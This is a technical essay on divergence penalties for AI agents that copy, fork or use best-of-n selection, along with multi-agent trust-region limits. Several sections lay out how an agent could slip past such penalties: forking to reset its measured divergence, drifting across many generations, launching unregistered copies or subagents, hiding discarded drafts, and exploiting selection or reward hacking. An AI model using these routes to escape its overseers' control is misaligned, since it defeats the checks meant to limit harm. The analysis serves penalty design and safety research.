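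A penalty that grows in proportion to the number of copies is much like a fixed penalty for each copy. *Multicopy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wolfe, Diamond and colleagues, 2023) studied agents that face such a penalty. The agent had to cross one of three bridges in a simple grid world, where random noise could make it slip. It could send up to three copies, and it received only the best copy's reward, minus the penalties for all the copies. Without noise, it learned to send one copy. It generally sent more copies as noise rose or the penalty per copy fell, and went back to one when both were so high that even three copies were unreliable.

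So a penalty for copying can discourage needless copies without preventing helpful ones. The copies also needed to coordinate only at the moment of copying and acted independently afterward, which makes that moment a convenient time to apply the penalty. However, Wolfe and colleagues set the penalties by hand and had no base policy, so their experiments don't show how large a penalty should be.

Their simplest example shows why an agent might want copies that individually perform worse. One option pays 10 on average with little variation, and the other pays 5 on average with a standard deviation of 30. If only the better of two results counts, two copies that take the steady option average about 11, while two that take the noisy option average about 22.

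### Forks and their shared past

Forking can cause double counting. Suppose a parent deviates by 2 nats and then splits into 50 forks. Each fork's record includes the parent's history, so comparing every complete record with the base policy and adding up the results counts the same 2 nats 50 times, for a total of 100 nats.

The chain rule counts it once. Let h be the shared history. If the forks act independently after the split,

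joint KL = KL( P(h) ‖ Q(h) ) + Σᵢ average of KL( P(xᵢ | h) ‖ Q(xᵢ | h) ).

If each fork deviates by another 0.1 nats after the split, the total is 2 + 50 × 0.1 = 7 nats. Adding up the forks' complete records would give 50 × 2.1 = 105 nats. When forks split again, the same rule applies, and each stretch of history between two splits counts once.

A designer could also make the opposite mistake and measure each fork only from the moment it splits off. This leaves out the parent's 2 nats, so an agent could deviate first, then fork itself and continue with its measured divergence reset to zero.

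If base forks carry out any plan they find in their parent's notes, the parent can steer all 50 forks, just as the lead copy steered the base copies that obeyed its messages. Counting the shared history once may then seem too lenient, because the parent's divergence is penalized only once. Suppose a base parent would write a certain harmful plan 13.5% of the time and the agent's parent always writes it, a divergence of ln(1/0.135) ≈ 2 nats. Expected harm is then 7.4 times that of a base parent with the same forks, regardless of the number of forks. If that is unacceptable, the designer needs base forks that don't obey inherited plans.

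Unlike an event in the parent's past, a change in its weights affects every new decision. If the parent modified itself to commit the harmful act 2% of the time instead of 1%, each fork makes that choice again and adds 0.0039 nats per opportunity. Fifty forks that inherit this modification and have one opportunity each together add about 0.20 nats.

### Parent or original?

When forks can modify themselves, the designer must choose whether to compare each fork with its parent or with the original base policy. Suppose a fork's behavior is normally distributed along one scale, and each modification shifts the mean by s standard deviations without changing the spread. The KL divergence between the old and new distributions is then s²/2.

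Shifting the mean of a normal distribution by half a standard deviation gives a divergence of 0.125 nats. If ten successive forks each shift this far from their parent in the same direction, their divergences from their parents add up to 1.25 nats. But the last fork is 5 standard deviations from the original, so comparing the two directly gives 5²/2 = 12.5 nats. Half the time, the last fork exceeds a result that the original exceeds once in 3.5 million attempts.

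| Generations | Shift in each (standard deviations) | Sum of comparisons with parents (nats) | Last fork compared with original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 12.5 |

If each fork is compared with its parent, an agent can deviate as far as it likes with almost no penalty by splitting the deviation over many generations. Summed KL reduces the penalty in the same way when an agent splits a deviation over many copies.

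With some other measures, the sum of each fork's divergence from its parent never understates the last fork's divergence from the original. The maximum log-ratio is one such measure. The ratio between the last fork's probabilities and the original's is the product of the ratios from one generation to the next, so its logarithm can't exceed the sum of each generation's maximum log-ratio. Total variation is another. Even with these measures, a cap on each generation is not enough, because ten generations that each double the chance of an act can make it 1,024 times as likely.

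Small KL divergences between neighboring policies in a chain don't guarantee a small divergence between its ends, as Cohen and colleagues show with an example. Suppose a trusted policy never performs some act, and a base model performs it with a very small probability. An agent that copies the base model exactly has no divergence from it, and the trusted policy's divergence from the base model is tiny. But the agent's divergence from the trusted policy is infinite, because the agent sometimes does what the trusted policy never does.

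### Resetting the reference in language-model training

Developers of language models often move the reference deliberately. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training the reasoning model R1-Zero for 10,400 steps and replacing the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. The KL term therefore measured only the change since the last replacement, which was at most one of 26 stretches. If every stretch had moved the model by half a standard deviation in the same direction, the 26 separate divergences would have added up to 3.25 nats, while the divergence from the original model would have been 84.5 nats. The real changes were surely less regular, but the KL term placed no fixed limit on them.

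The reference is usually reset because training stalls. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey updated since then, describes a 2025 method called ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). After a few hundred steps, the divergence from a fixed reference dominates the objective and the model stops learning. ProRL periodically replaces the reference with a recent version of the model and also resets the optimizer, which keeps running statistics on past updates.

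NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes the practice in detail. The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters in eight successive runs and reset the reference when validation scores fell or stopped improving. When they simply extended the first run, scores on a programming benchmark dropped sharply, and a reset restored them. By the end, the model had gained 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles over its starting point.

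There is some evidence that resetting helps, but it is not conclusive, because each reset also restarted the optimizer and the team changed data, rewards or other settings between several of the runs. The tasks also had answers that a program could check, so the model was less likely to exploit a faulty reward than in ordinary RLHF. In this setting the KL term mostly keeps training stable, so a developer who resets its reference isn't necessarily giving up a safeguard.

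If the penalty is meant to keep the model near a trusted policy, resetting the reference defeats that purpose. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a failure, typically between steps 100 and 300, in which reward rises steadily while divergence from the original model grows and held-out test scores fall. It recommends keeping the reference fixed and either raising β or stopping earlier, because a refreshed reference no longer ties the model to the original's abilities.

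*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) compromises by using a moving average of the model's past weights as the reference. This limits how fast the model changes but not how far it moves from its starting point. At each update, the average keeps a fraction η of its old value and takes the rest from the current model. If the model moves steadily by v per step, the average eventually trails it by about v/(1 − η). With η = 0.99 and a shift of 0.01 standard deviations per step, the gap settles at about one standard deviation, which gives a penalty of about 0.5 nats. After 1,000 steps, the model is 10 standard deviations from where it began, a divergence of 50 nats, but the penalty is still about 0.5 nats.

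A designer can penalize divergence from both a moving reference and the original model. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), which concerns image generators, adds the second penalty because drift from the original model increases the risk of reward hacking, but a strong penalty of this kind also slows learning. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) also uses a fixed reference, measuring drift from one common starting model for all the training methods it compares.

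When forks modify themselves, it seems essential to compare them with the original, and optional to compare them with their parent as well. People may still decide to adopt an improved fork as the new base policy after testing it, but the agent should not be able to make that decision by forking.

### Copies left out of the count

All of this assumes that the designer knows which copies exist. Stuart Armstrong's post *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* shows how an agent can escape an impact penalty, which is related to a divergence penalty, by building another agent that the penalty doesn't cover. The penalty he examines applies when an agent changes its own ability to achieve some side goal, compared with a baseline in which it does nothing.

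In Armstrong's example, a robot earns a reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The penalty depends on how quickly the first robot could reach a red button if it tried. The short route to the blue button passes close to the red one, so the first robot would have to take a long detour to avoid the penalty. Instead, it builds a second robot and sends that one along the short route. The first robot stays where it is, so its distance from the red button doesn't change and the penalty is zero.

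The agent escapes the penalty by giving up control of the second robot, which must not obey the first. If it did, the first could order it to press the red button, and this would count as the first robot's own ability.

How much of the penalty the agent can escape depends on the baseline. If the designer compares each action with doing nothing for that one step, the first robot can do nothing forever once the second exists, and the penalty is then zero whatever the second robot does. If the designer compares the situation with one in which the first robot had done nothing from the start, the second robot remains under some restrictions, such as not pressing the red button itself. Armstrong also finds that the trick lets an agent become more powerful than the penalty should allow, but a penalty for becoming less powerful still works.

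A divergence penalty measures what an agent does rather than what it could do, so the trick doesn't carry over directly. Suppose the designer records everything the agent outputs, including the code and instructions it writes for a subagent. The harm c(a) in the quantilizer's guarantee can include all the consequences of an action, including what a subagent does after the agent creates it. Capping the maximum log-ratio at ln(1/q) for the agent's whole output therefore limits expected harm to 1/q times the base policy's, even if nobody knows the subagent exists.

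The agent can exploit the loophole when the penalty covers only part of its output. If the designer only adds up the divergences of registered copies, the agent can launch 99 unregistered copies that are certain to do harm and incur no penalty for them, instead of 456 nats. If the designer also measures the launch with KL, the agent incurs one penalty for the launch, perhaps 9.2 nats, and none for anything the unregistered copies do afterward.

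Registering every copy is hard because what counts as a copy is partly a convention. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) compares institutions that treat the same copying of a skill differently. If every copy enters the market as a new supplier, there are 40 participants at the end. If the original owners instead license the skill to temporary programs without accounts, there are 24 participants and 64 short-lived programs, and a penalty summed over account holders would leave out all 64 programs.

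Armstrong doubts that anyone can define a subagent in advance. A robot might achieve the same result by setting a boulder rolling, and it makes little sense to ask what the boulder could have done instead. One commenter on the post argued that robust penalties would need detailed rules about responsibility, like those for deciding when a parent answers for a child. Another disagreed and held that simple measures already scale well to complex environments. For divergence penalties, measuring the agent's complete output looks more promising than trying to list its descendants, since it doesn't require a definition of a subagent. (Fake or unregistered identities cause similar trouble in other fields, under the name of Sybil attacks.)

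### What would the base policy do with 1,000 copies?

Comparing a group with base copies requires knowing what base copies would do in that group. But if the base model learned from human writing, its training data contains little or nothing written by someone who was running as 1,000 copies. The model will still assign probabilities to actions in that situation, and the penalty will use these as the trusted policy's probabilities.

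The proof by Cohen and colleagues shows how little protection such probabilities give. Its ideal Bayesian predictor is a weighted mixture of every computer program that might describe the trusted person's behavior, with more weight on shorter programs. For each program that fits the data, another behaves identically until some new event occurs and then pursues the reward. The data can't distinguish the two because the event has never happened. The second program is Δ bits longer, so its weight is about 2^Δ times smaller. An agent that switches to pursuing the reward after the event diverges from the predictor by at most about Δ · ln 2 nats, however long it continues.

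If the extra instructions took only 20 bits, the switch would add at most 13.9 nats of divergence. Real instructions would probably take more. The amount depends on how simple the event and the goal are to describe, not on how the trusted person would have behaved. More training data helps very little, because simple events, such as more than 1,000 copies running, keep happening for the first time.

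A group's total divergence depends on whether one predictor covers all the copies. If the designer treats the group as a single agent, the theorem applies to the group as a whole, and 13.9 nats can be enough for all 1,000 copies to switch. If each copy has a separate predictor based on its own history, every copy that switches could add another 13.9 nats, and the total could reach 13,900. The total would be much lower if the copies could read each other's messages, since each predictor's input would then show that other copies had already switched.

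Cohen and colleagues' language-model experiment shows a similar one-time divergence. The model played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The base policy was an unmodified Mixtral model, and the teacher could diverge from it by at most 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation. The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward, which made mutual silence a safe way to score. It used most of its allowance in the first few turns, and after that the base model predicted more silence.

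GPT-3.5 judged the base model's teaching better in about 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat teacher and 85% with the 10-nat teacher. It takes 10 nats to produce an event that has a 1 in 22,000 chance of occurring in a conversation under the base model, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers respond with repeated silence even that often. The base model therefore seems to assign too high a probability to simple, strange behavior. This was a small experiment with one model, and silence isn't a catastrophe. The result supports the claim that a predictor is slow to rule out simple behavior, but not the theorem as a whole.

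As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic base policy. It gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model gives it, and assigns the remaining probability to asking a person for help. Suppose three equally plausible models put the chance that a trusted person would launch 1,000 copies at 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and zero. Their average is about 1 in 300, so launching the copies adds 5.7 nats to the KL divergence. The pessimistic policy gives the launch a probability of zero, so the agent can't launch the copies without asking. If one of the plausible models is correct, a KL limit relative to the pessimistic policy is at least as strict as one relative to the trusted person.

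That suits a decision like launching 1,000 copies, where asking once is a small burden compared with the damage a mistake could do. It is less practical for the thousands of small decisions the copies make afterward. Nobody has yet found a practical way to compute such a policy for language models, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it.

Other researchers have found that letting a policy move further from the base policy can help. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a robot navigated better when trained without the KL penalty, probably because the penalty had kept it close to the base policy's behavior around obstacle arrangements that were rare in the original data. The pessimistic reward model described earlier, from *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, also produced policies that performed well despite a large KL divergence. Neither result concerns groups of copies, but both suggest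 that a base policy's predictions in unfamiliar situations can obstruct good behavior as well as permit bad behavior.

Designers can make the situation more familiar by running groups of base copies in a closed environment and recording what they do. Some evidence suggests that such groups behave in regular ways. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) analyzes thousands of AI agents that found a public wiki in June 2026 and used it to help one another pass a timed test. Each agent tended to choose an option with a probability close to that option's share of what the agent could see. This one rule accounted for where the agents wrote, what they called themselves and how they worded their messages.

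A simple model of copying described these agents well, but a baseline of independent copies would not have. A designer could fit a copying model to groups of base copies and use it as Q_joint. The fitted model would be most trustworthy for groups of the sizes tested, and an agent that launched ten times as many copies would again be in a situation nobody had observed.

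## What if every copy behaves normally and only the best result is used?

In best-of-n sampling, n copies of the base policy each draft an answer to the same request, and only the highest-scoring draft is used. All four rules give a penalty of zero. The sum, average and maximum are zero because no copy departs from the base policy. Joint measurement of the drafts adds nothing because the copies draft independently, so their total correlation is zero. But the chosen answer can be very different from what a single base copy would usually produce.

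Suppose each of 99 base copies proposes the harmful act from the running example with probability 0.01, and the act gets the highest score whenever it is proposed. The system carries out the act if at least one copy proposes it. The probability of that is 1 − 0.99⁹⁹ ≈ 63%, compared with 1% for a single base copy.

### How far selection moves the answer

Let u be an answer's rank, meaning the share of base answers that score below it. If no two answers tie, a base copy's rank is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The winner ranks below u only if all n drafts do, which has probability uⁿ. The derivative of this is the winner's density,

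n · uⁿ⁻¹,

compared with a density of 1 for a single base copy. The log-ratio at rank u is therefore ln n + (n − 1) · ln u. Averaged over winners, ln u equals ∫ n · uⁿ⁻¹ · ln u du = −1/n, so

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

| Copies | KL divergence (nats) | Maximum log-ratio (nats) | Chance that the winner outscores a fresh base answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.30 | 90.9% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 4.61 | 99.0% |
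| 1,000 | 5.91 | 6.91 | 99.9% |

The win rate in the last column is n/(n + 1). *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows that no policy with the same KL divergence beats this win rate by as much as one percentage point.

Choosing the number of copies, n, amounts to choosing how strongly to penalize divergence. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025), in *BOND*, point out that best-of-n gives the same distribution as RLHF with penalty weight β = 1/(n − 1) and a particular reward, which is ln u when there are no ties. Going from 10 copies to 100 therefore has the same effect as cutting β from 0.11 to 0.01.

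Many papers treated the KL formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that it is only an upper bound in general. Their counterexample is a base policy that gives one of two answers with equal probability. The worse answer wins only if all n copies draft it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. Even if the better answer always won, its probability would only double, so the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, whereas the formula gives 5.91 nats for 1,000 copies.

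The formula overestimates the divergence when several copies draft the same answer. If no answer has a base probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. The formula is therefore nearly exact for long texts, which copies almost never repeat word for word, but inaccurate for short choices. In the example of 99 copies that each either propose an act or don't, it gives 3.61 nats instead of the true 2.25.

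### A cap that holds for any score

The maximum log-ratio is easier to bound. An answer y can win only if at least one copy drafts it, and each of the n copies does so with probability Q(y). Therefore

P(y) ≤ n · Q(y).

Choosing the best of n copies' answers makes any given answer at most n times as likely as it would be from a single copy, however the answers are scored. Sessa and colleagues give an exact formula for the distribution of the selected answer, which implies the same limit.

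The winner's expected harm is at most n times that of a single base copy, by the same argument used for quantilizers. Best-of-n therefore has the same guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. The quantilizer always picks from the top 1/n of base answers. For large n, the best-of-n winner comes from that group only about 63% of the time, and best-of-n has a KL divergence almost one nat lower than the quantilizer's.

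The selected draft can't do more harm than all n drafts would do together if they all took effect. Selection therefore needs a penalty of no more than ln n nats, the same penalty the single-agent baseline applied to running n unmodified copies.

This cap is useful mainly against rare disasters. With 1,000 copies, an act that has a one-in-a-billion chance under the base policy has at most a one-in-a-million chance of happening. If the base policy makes a mistake 30% of the time, the cap no longer limits that mistake once there are four copies.

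Instead of fixing n in advance, an agent could keep drafting until the harmful act appears and then carry it out. The cap still holds if n is the expected number of drafts, by a standard result called Wald's identity, provided that the decision to stop depends only on the drafts the agent has already seen. An act with a base rate of 1% takes 100 drafts on average to appear, and this procedure raises its probability to 100%, exactly 100 times the base rate.

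### Measuring after selection

To detect selection, the designer has to measure divergence on the answer that takes effect. The usual method misses selection because it compares a copy's probability for its own text with the base model's probability for the same text. These are equal for an unmodified copy, so the log-ratio is zero for the selected answer as well as for every discarded draft.

The same behavior would incur a penalty if a model had learned it in training. Sessa and colleagues' BOND method trains one model to directly produce the kind of answer that would win best-of-n. A model that perfectly imitated the winners of best-of-100 would diverge from the base model by up to 3.62 nats, and the usual comparison would detect this.

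A designer with access to the score can estimate the winner's log-ratio from its rank. Sessa and colleagues estimate ranks by drawing extra base answers to the same prompt and counting how many score no higher. They used 16 per prompt in one summarization experiment. More are needed when n is large, because the formula multiplies ln u by n − 1, which magnifies any error in the rank. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate based on the winner's probability under the base model. They conjecture that on average it never understates the KL divergence. They have not proved this, but it held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests.

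A simpler method is to treat the selector as one more copy, whose action is its choice of draft. A base selector that picked uniformly at random would choose each draft with probability 1/n, so a selector that always takes the top-scoring draft adds exactly ln n nats to the joint divergence. This amount is never less than the divergence of the final answer, and the designer only needs the number of drafts to calculate it. It is too strict when the drafts are nearly identical, because choosing among them changes little.

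The count of drafts has to include the discarded ones. If an agent makes 1,000 drafts but the log contains only ten, the penalty is 2.3 nats instead of 6.9.

### What happens to quality as n grows

In 2022, Gao and colleagues published curves in which the score kept rising under stronger optimization while true quality rose and then fell. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that an imperfect score doesn't always cause this decline. A score that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so adding copies can't make the winner systematically worse.

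The outcome depends on how good the top-ranked answers really are. With 64 copies, nearly half of all winners come from the top 1% of base answers. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that expected quality can't switch between rising and falling more often as the number of copies grows than it does as rank rises. If quality never falls as rank rises, adding copies never lowers expected quality.

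Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four ways true quality can change as selection gets stronger. It can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They also tested small proxy reward models, some trained with a quarter of the preference labels wrong. For each of 800 prompts, the proxies ranked 12,600 answers from a 1.4-billion-parameter model, and a larger reward model stood in for true quality. In some runs quality rose and then fell, and in others it fell from the start.

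Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found steep declines when they checked the selected answers against correct answers instead of scoring them with a second reward model. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote up to 512 answers per question, and a reward model called OASST selected one. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BBH-Hard (mixed reasoning tasks).

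| Test | Best accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 | Best accuracy with an unfamiliarity penalty | At n = 512 with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| BBH-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

The penalty in the last two columns lowers the score of answers that differ from typical base answers. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and its error on a new answer measures how unfamiliar that answer is. In one case, OASST ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. On MATH-500 and BBH-Hard, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring OASST worked best.

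Stronger reward models seem to be much less prone to this. Gui and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each problem in GSM8K and MATH-500. They found no statistically supported decline with four reward models that saw both question and answer in the normal format. They also tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. The top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations, all of which involved writing code. In one case, the program that the InternLM2-7B reward model scored highest out of 32 was correct 17 percentage points less often than a program picked at random.

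So selecting answers by an imperfect score doesn't usually make them worse, at least with up to a few hundred copies. But a good result with 256 copies doesn't show that 10,000 is safe, because a defect confined to the highest-scoring 0.1% of answers has little effect until the number of copies approaches 1,000.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, went further, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. With few copies the higher average decides the winner. With many copies the winner comes from the extremes, where wrong answers may dominate. If both kinds of score follow normal distributions and wrong answers have the larger spread, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct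 one at roughly

n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

This happens at about 23 copies if the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.4, and at about 3,000 if the standard deviations differ by 0.25. Yano and colleagues also estimated this point from the scores alone and stopped drafting there. This improved accuracy and reduced computation on problems where more drafts made the result worse.

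### Several rounds and several selectors

When selection happens in rounds, the values of n multiply. Sessa and colleagues observe that applying best-of-n to the winners of an earlier best-of-n gives the same distribution as best-of-n² from the original policy. M rounds are equivalent to best-of-nᴹ, so ten rounds of best-of-2 are equivalent to best-of-1,024.

As with successive forks, comparing each round only with the one before understates the total KL divergence. The divergences of the ten rounds add up to 10 · (ln 2 − 1/2) ≈ 1.93 nats, but the final policy is 5.93 nats from the original.

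Without further training, the agent would still need all 1,024 drafts. BOND avoids this by training the model toward its own best-of-2 winners, then repeating the process with the new model as the reference. In the summarization experiment, the score kept rising under this method but leveled off when the researchers trained toward the winners of a fixed best-of-4, 8 or 16. Because selection builds up over repeated rounds, counting only the drafts in the latest round would miss most of it.

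The factors also multiply when separate selectors choose the parts of one product. Suppose a program has ten parts and is dangerous only if each part contains a certain fragment, which appears in 1% of base drafts of that part. Base copies writing independently would produce the dangerous program with probability 10⁻²⁰. If the agent drafts 100 complete programs and picks one, the cap limits that probability to 10⁻¹⁸. If it instead drafts each part 100 times and every selector favors the fragment, each part contains its fragment 63% of the time, and the whole program is dangerous about 1% of the time. Both methods use 1,000 drafts of parts, and in neither does any part's fragment become more than 100 times as likely as in a base draft, which is the cap for each part.

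## How do multi-agent training methods divide a divergence limit among agents?

Most methods give every agent the same limit regardless of team size, although theory implies that each agent's limit should shrink as the team grows. These limits keep learning stable by restricting how far an agent moves from its own previous policy in each training update, whereas the penalties discussed so far are meant to keep the agent safe by holding it near a trusted base policy. An agent can therefore stay within the limit at every update and still end up far from where it began, as can happen with forks that are compared only with their parents.

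Combining several agents' changes raises the same mathematical problem in both cases, though, and here researchers have tested their answers on simulated teams.

### Why training limits each update

Reinforcement learning collects experience with the old policy and uses it to estimate how much reward a new policy would get. The estimate assumes that the new policy meets the same situations as the old one, which is only roughly true. A trust region is a limit on how far one update may move the policy, so that the estimate stays usable.

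Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2023), in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*, start from a theorem that Schulman and colleagues proved for a single agent. Let α be the largest total variation between the old and new policies in any situation. Let ξ be the largest advantage, meaning how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average in that situation. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. The estimate can overstate the new policy's return by at most

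4ξγα² / (1 − γ)².

Halving an update roughly halves its estimated gain but cuts the worst possible error to a quarter. A small enough update in a direction with a positive estimated gain is therefore sure to help.

PPO approximates a trust region by clipping. It computes the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one and stops rewarding changes that take the ratio outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. If an action turned out better than average, raising its ratio improves the objective only up to 1.2. Clipping doesn't impose a hard cap, so ratios can still move outside the range.

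### Joint and independent ratios

With several agents, the designer can clip each agent's ratio separately or clip the ratio for the whole team's action. Two widely used methods, independent PPO and multi-agent PPO, clip each agent's ratio separately. If the agents choose independently given what each observes, the joint ratio is the product of the individual ones, so ten agents clipped at 20% each can make a joint action 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2 times as likely in one update. To keep the joint ratio within 1.2, each agent's ratio could rise by only about 1.8%.

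| Agents | Largest joint ratio if each agent may reach 1.2 | Increase left to each agent by a joint limit of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 20% |
| 10 | 6.2 | 1.8% |
| 27 | about 137 | 0.68% |
| 99 | about 69 million | 0.18% |

These are worst cases, in which every ratio reaches its limit in the same direction. If ten ratios each rise or fall at random by a similar factor, the changes partly cancel, and the joint ratio typically shifts by a factor of about 1.8.

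Separate clipping works better than the table suggests when updates are small. Zou and colleagues prove that, at the old policy, an objective built from separate ratios has the same gradient as one built from the joint ratio, so separate ratios give the right direction at first. They become misleading as the update grows. If ten agents each raise a probability by 1%, their increases add up to 10% and the joint increase is 10.5%. At 20% each, the sum is 200% but the joint increase is 519%.

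### Why one agent's guarantee fails in a team

Schulman's theorem assumes that an action taken in a given situation has the same consequences before and after the update. Teammates who are also learning break this assumption. Suppose a simulated soldier learns that advancing works, because a teammate always advanced too in the recorded battles. If the same update teaches the teammate to hold back, the soldier has learned from battles that no longer reflect how the teammate behaves. A tight limit on the soldier's own change would not help, because the mismatch comes from the teammate's change.

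Sun and colleagues handle this by replacing the old policies with the new ones one agent at a time. The total change in what an agent experiences is then a sum of N changes, one for each of the N agents. In their theorem, α becomes the sum of all the agents' total variation distances, averaged over situations, and the error in an agent's estimated return is at most

2Nγξα / (1 − γ)².

They conclude that a team should limit the sum of the distances. If there are N agents and the total limit is δ, each agent can have a limit of δ/N. Clipping can approximate this, because keeping the ratio of an agent's new to old action probabilities between 1/(1 + ε) and 1 + ε limits its total variation distance to ε. The actions that become more likely each gain at most ε times their old probability, and those old probabilities add up to at most one.

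The rule is sensible, but the theorem as stated doesn't support it very well, because it can't guarantee an improvement at ordinary discount factors. Changing an agent's policy can shift its average advantage in any situation by at most 2ξ times the total variation of that change, so the estimated gain can't exceed 2ξα/(1 − γ). The possible error is Nγ/(1 − γ) times that limit, or 990 times for ten agents and a discount factor of 0.99. Making the update smaller doesn't help, because the gain and the error bound shrink in the same proportion.

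The weakness comes from one loose step that is easy to repair. The proof multiplies the change in how often situations arise by the effect of an agent's new behavior within a situation. Both factors are small when the update is small, but the proof replaces the effect with the constant ξ. Suppose we keep it instead, and let T be the sum of each agent's largest total variation in any situation. The error is then at most

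4ξγT² / (1 − γ)².

This repair is derived here from their proof, and they do not state it themselves. It has the same form as the single-agent theorem, with the team's summed distance T in place of one agent's distance, and it removes the extra factor of N. If each agent's largest distance is δ/N, then T is at most δ and the error bound is the same for a team of any size.

The theorem's estimates require experience collected after some teammates have updated but before others have. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that no practical method can collect this experience and that using ordinary experience instead biases the estimates.

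### What happened in StarCraft

Sun and colleagues tested clipping on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of simulated battles in which each agent controls one unit. The number of agents ranged from two to 27, depending on the map.

On a map with five agents, clipping only loosely limited the ratios as training reused the same batch of experience. With a clipping range of 0.1, some ratios exceeded 1.2, and with a range of 0.3, they grew as high as 1.6. Clipping still greatly reduced total variation distance. With a range of 0.1, every agent's average distance stayed below 0.2, whereas without clipping the distances were spread almost evenly from 0 to 0.8.

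They then kept the range at 0.1 and changed the number of agents. The sum of the agents' total variation distances grew almost in proportion to team size, so a fixed limit per agent did not give a fixed limit for the team.

This seemed to affect learning. In one comparison, a range of 0.1 gave steadily rising returns and the best results on all four maps. With ranges of 0.5 and 1.0, learning soon stalled, especially on the maps with 10 and 27 agents. The recommended ranges for those two maps are below 0.1, such as 0.08, 0.05 or 0.03. A range of 0.01 was too small on maps with five and eight agents, where each update hardly improved the policy.

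The results support using smaller ranges for larger teams but don't establish that the range should shrink as 1/N. The researchers chose ranges of 0.1 or 0.05 by hand when they compared independent and multi-agent PPO.

The researchers also compared joint clipping with separate clipping at ranges of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, on the maps with 10 and 27 agents. Joint clipping did better at 0.1, and its lead was larger at 0.5. They suggest that dividing a limit equally among agents may be a poor approach. But the same range is a much stricter limit when applied to the joint ratio. With 27 agents, separate clipping at 0.1 allows a joint ratio of up to 13, while joint clipping stops rewarding increases beyond 1.1. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of measuring the team jointly from the benefit of the tighter limit.

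Joint clipping's one advantage over an equal split is that it lets changes offset each other. With a joint range of 0.1, each of the 27 ratios can move by only about 0.35% if they all rise together, but typically by about 1.8% if they rise and fall independently.

### Updating agents one at a time

An older remedy is to update the agents in sequence, with each update accounting for the ones before it. Kuba and colleagues published this approach in 2022 with a guarantee that the team's return never falls. The approach relies on splitting the advantage of a joint action into a sum of the agents' own contributions, much as the chain rule splits joint KL divergence into one term per copy.

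*B2MAPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that sequential training is slow and gets slower as agents are added. As a compromise, it groups agents that hardly depend on one another into batches, updates the agents in each batch together, and takes the batches in order. In the paper's tests, this cut training time by 60.4% compared with an agent-by-agent method.

Their error bound also depends on the total variation of each batch's update. If the advantage estimates are exact and the updates small, it comes to about

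4ξγ / (1 − γ)² · Σₖ αₖ · (α₁ + … + αₖ),

where αₖ is the distance that batch k moves. For many equal batches, this is about half of what the repaired simultaneous bound gives. Sequential updating therefore relaxes the limit somewhat but leaves the dependence on summed distance in place.

Copies of one model pose a more basic obstacle. Zhang and colleagues point out that sequential methods assume one agent's update leaves the others unchanged, which is false when agents share a network. Copies usually run on the same weights, so a single update changes them all.

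### What a limit on the average permits

Zou and colleagues' method, MA-FPPO, stops updating the agents' policy when the KL divergence between the old and new policies, averaged over active agents, exceeds 0.02 nats. Zou and colleagues prove that an average of δ over n active agents permits a joint divergence of n · δ, because independent agents' divergences add up. At the 0.02 limit, that is 0.2 nats for ten agents and 1.98 nats for 99.

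A single agent could also use up the whole team's limit. If the policies of nine out of ten agents don't change, the tenth agent's policy can change by 0.2 nats in one update. A standard inequality limits total variation to the square root of half the KL divergence, so the tenth agent's action probabilities could shift by up to 0.32, compared with 0.10 if it had its own limit of 0.02 nats.

MA-FPPO makes dilution harder in its StarCraft tasks by averaging only over agents that have more than one legal action. An agent with only one can't diverge, so counting it would lower the average without reducing any agent's divergence. An agent that has a choice but behaves as before still lowers the average.

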